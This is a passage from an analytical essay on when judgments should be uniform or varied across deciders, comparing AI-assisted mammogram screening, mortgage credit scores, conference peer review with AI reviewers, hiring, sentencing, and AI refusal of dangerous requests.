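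A hospital or benefits agency can build an ensemble by itself because it already controls all its cases. Employers would need a central vendor, such as pymetrics, which could cheaply run each applicant's game results through several clients' models for similar jobs and average the scores. But averaging wouldn't help someone who had played the games with a fever. To correct for that, the vendor would have to collect different evidence, which is more expensive.

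Competitors that pool their judgments may also face legal problems. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain et al.) cites lawsuits alleging that landlords illegally fixed rents by sharing a pricing algorithm made by RealPage. Employers that shared assessments of applicants would need to make sure they weren't also coordinating pay.

If the ensemble is no more accurate than its best member on past cases, its members probably share too many errors or have the wrong weights. Even a good ensemble is a monoculture if every decider uses it, so the institution should keep the separate scores as well as the average. When the scores for a case differ widely, the institution can draw lots or send the case to someone who hasn't seen any of them.

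## Applying the questions to medicine, credit, peer review and other domains

In many countries, two radiologists have long read every mammogram in breast-screening programmes, and a meeting or a third doctor settles their disagreements. AI systems can now do part of this work, and they are taking on similar work for lenders and scientific conferences. How uniform the judgments should be in each domain depends mainly on how well people can check the answer and who suffers when one decider gets it wrong.

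### Reading mammograms

A breast screening programme can check many of its judgments because whether a woman has cancer is a matter of fact. If the radiologists call her back, further tests usually show within weeks whether she has it. If they send her home, the programme learns of a possible mistake only if doctors find cancer before her next screening, which is called an interval cancer.

When a cancer is found between screenings, the radiologists who read the earlier scan may have done nothing wrong. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the scans of 119 Swiss women with these interval cancers. In 69% of them, radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a share of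 41% in a smaller group of 46. An AI system marked the cancer's location in 16 of those 46 cases, but marked the wrong place in another 11. An audit based only on the system's risk scores would count those 11 cases as correct warnings too.

Radiologists also disagree about signs that are visible. Joann Elmore and colleagues (1994) gave ten radiologists the same 150 mammograms. Depending on the radiologist, 74% to 96% of the women with cancer would have been sent for immediate further tests, as would 11% to 65% of the women without it. Some of this variation comes from different views about how many false alarms are acceptable to find one more cancer. But a screening programme can set one standard for all its radiologists, so the variation is still unwanted.

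The strongest evidence on AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and gave the radiologists decision support. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. AI-supported reading required 44% fewer readings, which implies that roughly one scan in eight still had two readers.

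*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared the interval cancers in the two groups. The table combines the paper's results with the trial's earlier detection rates. The paper's results are as given by HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and epocrates. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

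| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That overstates the result, because the difference was only about 11 women and was not statistically significant. The trial does show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, with far less work for radiologists.

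The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two thirds of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening and would remain even if the interval cancer rate had not fallen. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed the women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* judges that the benefit is probably genuine, since most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

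MASAI can't show what would happen if every hospital used the same model. An individual woman gains little from variety between hospitals, because she normally goes to only one. She benefits more if the judgments of her own scan are independent. In MASAI, the software helped the radiologist and may have influenced their judgment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result. If the AI score was high enough, the scan went to a meeting even if neither radiologist had been suspicious. This keeps the judgments separate but doesn't save radiologists' time.

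Variety between hospitals matters more to the programme as a whole. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one commercial system on Norwegian scans. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist sees, from 12.9% to 6.5%. If every hospital used the same system, a bad update could double that share in all of them just as quickly.

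Such a fault would be hard to notice. Suppose a country screens a million women a year and an update raises the interval cancer rate from 1.6 to 1.8 per 1,000, which is 200 more women a year. A region comparing two groups of 50,000 women probably couldn't tell the increase from chance. A national comparison of the years before and after the update would include enough women, but other things might also have changed. If half the country had kept the old version, the programme could compare the two halves over the same period.

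This variety need not reduce accuracy much. The newer version had a 92.8% chance of giving a scan with cancer a higher score than a scan without it, and for three rival systems tested on Norwegian data, that chance was between 92.1% and 92.8%. A programme could set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum rate of false alarms, require a radiologist to read every scan, and let regions use different systems or install updates at different times. It would still have to check that the systems miss different cancers, because similar accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

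### Credit scores for mortgages

A credit score predicts from a person's financial records how likely they are to repay a loan. For decades, US mortgage lenders have relied on one formula, Classic FICO. They sell most conventional mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that package the loans for investors. The investors never meet the borrowers, so they want a score of 700 to mean the same thing whichever lender reports it. A common score also lets the two companies use a single table to set what they charge for risk, and helps their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), see whether a lender's standards have fallen.

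Relying on one score also has drawbacks. Its owner faces little competition, and the head of the FHFA claims FICO has raised its price by 1,800% since 2020. Someone who has always paid the rent but never borrowed may also have no score at any lender. VantageScore, which the three main US credit bureaus created, can also use rent, phone and utility payments. Its maker says the current version can score 33 million more adults than before, according to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*.

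Orrick's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models* (2026) explains that a 2018 law required the FHFA to set up a process for approving other credit scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting VantageScore from selected lenders in spring 2026 and from all their approved lenders in September. At first, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the price of a loan. Bolivar's *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (2026) reports that since 1 October both scores have used the same price table with no deduction. In September, 37% of the conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system already included a VantageScore.

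Lenders may pick whichever credit score is more favorable to the borrower. *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul*, in National Mortgage Professional, notes that lenders could already choose between FICO and VantageScore for each loan. A lender that sells its loans gains from a better price and may bear little of the loss if the borrower defaults. The choice can matter a lot for an individual borrower. An executive at a large lender that offers VantageScore described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, though he presumably picked a striking example.

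Suppose two scores are equally accurate, and each differs from a borrower's true creditworthiness by an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points. One borrower is truly 10 points below a lender's cutoff and another is 10 points above it. Their chances of approval depend on how the lender uses the scores:

| Rule | Borrower 10 points below | Borrower 10 points above |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 31% | 69% |
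| Higher of two | 52% | 90% |
| Higher of two, with the cutoff raised 11 points | 27% | 73% |
| Lower of two | 10% | 48% |
| Average of two | 24% | 76% |

Taking the higher score raises the average score by about 11 points without making anyone more likely to repay. But if the cutoff rises by the same amount, the lender makes slightly better decisions than it would with one score. Averaging the two scores works better still, though it requires paying for both on every loan. So a second score can improve lending if prices and cutoffs account for how lenders choose between the two.

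Dropping the 20-point deduction may have been a mistake. If VantageScores tend to be higher than FICO scores for equally risky borrowers, the new table underprices some loans. If they don't, the deduction penalised borrowers for no reason. Analysts can check by comparing the default rates of borrowers with a given VantageScore and borrowers with the same FICO score. MBA NewsLink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac planned to publish more historical scores, which should help outside analysts make such comparisons.

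The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, has chosen the opposite rule. From January 2027, if a lender submits more than one type of credit score, the lowest result counts, and the application gets automatic approval only if it qualifies under every model. But the lender decides which scores to submit, so it can avoid the rule by sending only the highest. The rule would work as a safeguard only if lenders had to submit the same set of scores for every borrower.

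The number of credit reports also matters. Lenders now get one from each of the three bureaus. Finkelstein (2026) reports in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* that, according to Bank of America Securities, using two bureaus instead of three would raise scores under either model. Both scores also draw on the same bureaus' files. An unpaid debt listed by mistake could therefore lower both, which makes the second score a less independent check than it seems.

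If mortgage lenders' scoring overrates many similar borrowers, many may default at the same time, and the resulting home sales can push down house prices and cause more defaults. Having several evaluators doesn't protect against inflated ratings if the seller can choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities could approach several rating agencies and use the most favourable ratings.

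The meaning of the number therefore needs to be uniform, so that the same price corresponds to the same risk whichever score a lender uses. Lenders should also have to choose a score, or an average, before they see either result. Inman's *NAR praises FHFA move on VantageScore 4.0 credit scoring* (2026) reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now disclose VantageScores to investors alongside the older scores. That would help investors notice selective reporting, but only for loans that have both scores.

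### Scientific peer review

Conferences and journals ask several researchers to judge each paper. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested how much the decision depends on who those researchers are. Each time, the organisers had two separate committees judge about a tenth of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

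| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |

The 2021 figure counts 118 withdrawn papers as cases where the committees agreed. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers, almost the same as in 2014. They agreed least about the best work. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

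Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts. Quality that the reviewers agreed on accounted for 1.28, differences in reviewers' general severity for 0.24, and reviewers' individual opinions of each paper for 1.27. In noise audit terms, differences in severity are level noise, and the individual opinions combine pattern noise and occasion noise. Adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers, as the conference already did, therefore removes only about a sixth of the variation between reviewers.

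Nobody can check directly which opinions were right, so Cortes and Lawrence looked at how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers the correlation was weak, at 0.22, and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and scores vary less among accepted papers, which makes any correlation harder to see. Still, the results suggest that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

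The 2021 organisers asked committee leaders why the decisions had differed. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some committees had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof.

If a borderline paper gets into a conference because one committee felt generous, the variation is noise, and the organizers could openly draw lots instead. But disagreement is useful when one reviewer finds an error in a proof, because the others can check it. Organizers who want reliable decisions should therefore want reviewers to notice different things, even though the verdict shouldn't depend on who the reviewers are.

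Together, AI reviewers may raise a narrower range of criticisms than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The researchers compared the official human reviews with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. When they paired criticisms of the same paper by two different AI systems, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two people and 5% for a person and an AI system.

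The AI reviews were often good. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The quality of the AI reviews may explain part of the overlap, since each system could list at most five problems and may have chosen the most important. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI system barely reduced the variety of criticisms, but three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the specific criticisms that the human reviewers made.

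In real reviews, the difference looks smaller. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined 75,800 reviews from the 2026 round of ICLR, another machine learning conference. A detector had classed 21% of them as AI-generated. On a measure of text similarity, AI-generated reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 and the other reviews 0.467. The difference was larger when the researchers had AI systems review 60 of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews.

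In one study, having an AI system rewrite a paper without improving the science raised its AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. If many conferences used similar AI reviewers, authors could raise their scores at all of them in the same way.

Two reviews can use similar wording without making the same criticism, so Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the problems each review raised and match those that were the same. If one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is one sixth, or 17%. The average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average in 2027, down from 6.12 in 2026, although individual reviews did not raise fewer problems.

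In those two rounds, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Rewriting human reviews in an AI style raised their overlap by less than one point, so style explains little of the difference. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector can't identify, or something else may have changed. Language models did the matching, and AI systems wrote the preprint's code and text, so the result needs independent confirmation.

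A randomised trial at the conference ICML gives some reassurance about how language models affect peer review decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing. The acceptance rate was 26.5% under the ban and 27.0% under the other policy, and the average scores were almost identical. However, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, which would make any effect look smaller. The averages also can't show whether the reviewers of one paper had become more alike.

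Variety has no value if it comes from bad reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training AI reviewers on AI-written reviews made their ratings and the content of their reviews less varied, but it includes the caveat that more diverse reviews are not necessarily better. A conference can test for useful variety by counting the correct and important problems that each extra reviewer adds.

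On this evidence, a conference should fix its criteria and procedures but keep its reviewers independent. It could add one AI review to several human ones, and show it to the human reviewers only after they have submitted their own. Variety between conferences also matters, because authors can submit rejected papers elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues. If those venues had all relied on the same AI reviewer, fewer of them might have got a real second chance.

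### Hiring, sentencing and dangerous requests

In hiring, employers never learn how the people they rejected would have performed, and the pymetrics data don't show whether the applicants rejected everywhere were good candidates. All employers should therefore meet minimum standards, such as testing for racial gaps in each position and letting applicants correct their records and be reassessed. Beyond those standards, they could use different tools or share a good ensemble. Different tools matter most for first interviews, where the number of places isn't fixed.

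In sentencing, no later event reveals the right answer, and a defendant can't go to a different court system, so differences that depend only on the judge are unwanted. The courts should share criteria and a fairly narrow range of sentences, and they should audit charging decisions too. Judges should still be able to depart from the range for stated reasons, and someone should collect those reasons in case the rule itself is wrong, as the sentencing rule for crack cocaine was.

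One AI model complying with a dangerous request can be enough to cause the full harm, so every provider should refuse the same short list of requests that could lead to very large and irreversible harm. Providers can use different safeguards and set different limits on other requests.

### The domains compared

The table marks a cell as contested when researchers disagree or the evidence is too thin to settle the question. Losses compound when one failure makes further failures more likely, which is different from the same failure happening in many places.

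| Domain | Checkable answer | One yes enough for harm or for benefit | Places fixed in number | Losses that compound | Level of uniformity that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Mostly, but sometimes years later | Benefit, if one reader's suspicion leads to a second look | No | No, though a shared fault may go unnoticed for years | Minimum standard and procedure, with different systems or versions between regions |
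| Mortgage credit scores | Yes, but only for people who got a loan | Both: a good borrower gets a home, or investors get a bad loan | Only partly, since lenders can invest elsewhere | Yes, through defaults and house prices | A common scale and a fixed rule for choosing the score. **Contested:** whether the present price table achieves this |
| Peer review | **Contested:** reviewers can check errors, but importance is partly a matter of opinion | Benefit, if one reviewer finds a flaw or one venue accepts a good paper | Partly, at conferences with limited space | **Contested:** AI reviews may narrow later AI reviewers | Criteria and procedure, with independent reviewers |
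| Hiring | Partly, and only for people hired | Benefit | Jobs mostly, interviews no | **Contested:** rejection may make later rejection more likely | Minimum standard. **Contested:** whether employers may share an evaluator |
| Sentencing | No | Neither, since one court decides | No | Partly, since a criminal record can lengthen later sentences | Criteria, procedure and a narrow range. **Contested:** how far judges may depart from it |
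| Dangerous requests | Partly, since experts can judge whether an answer would help | Harm | No | Yes, for example if a pathogen spreads | The same refusal everywhere for a short list. **Contested:** what belongs on it |
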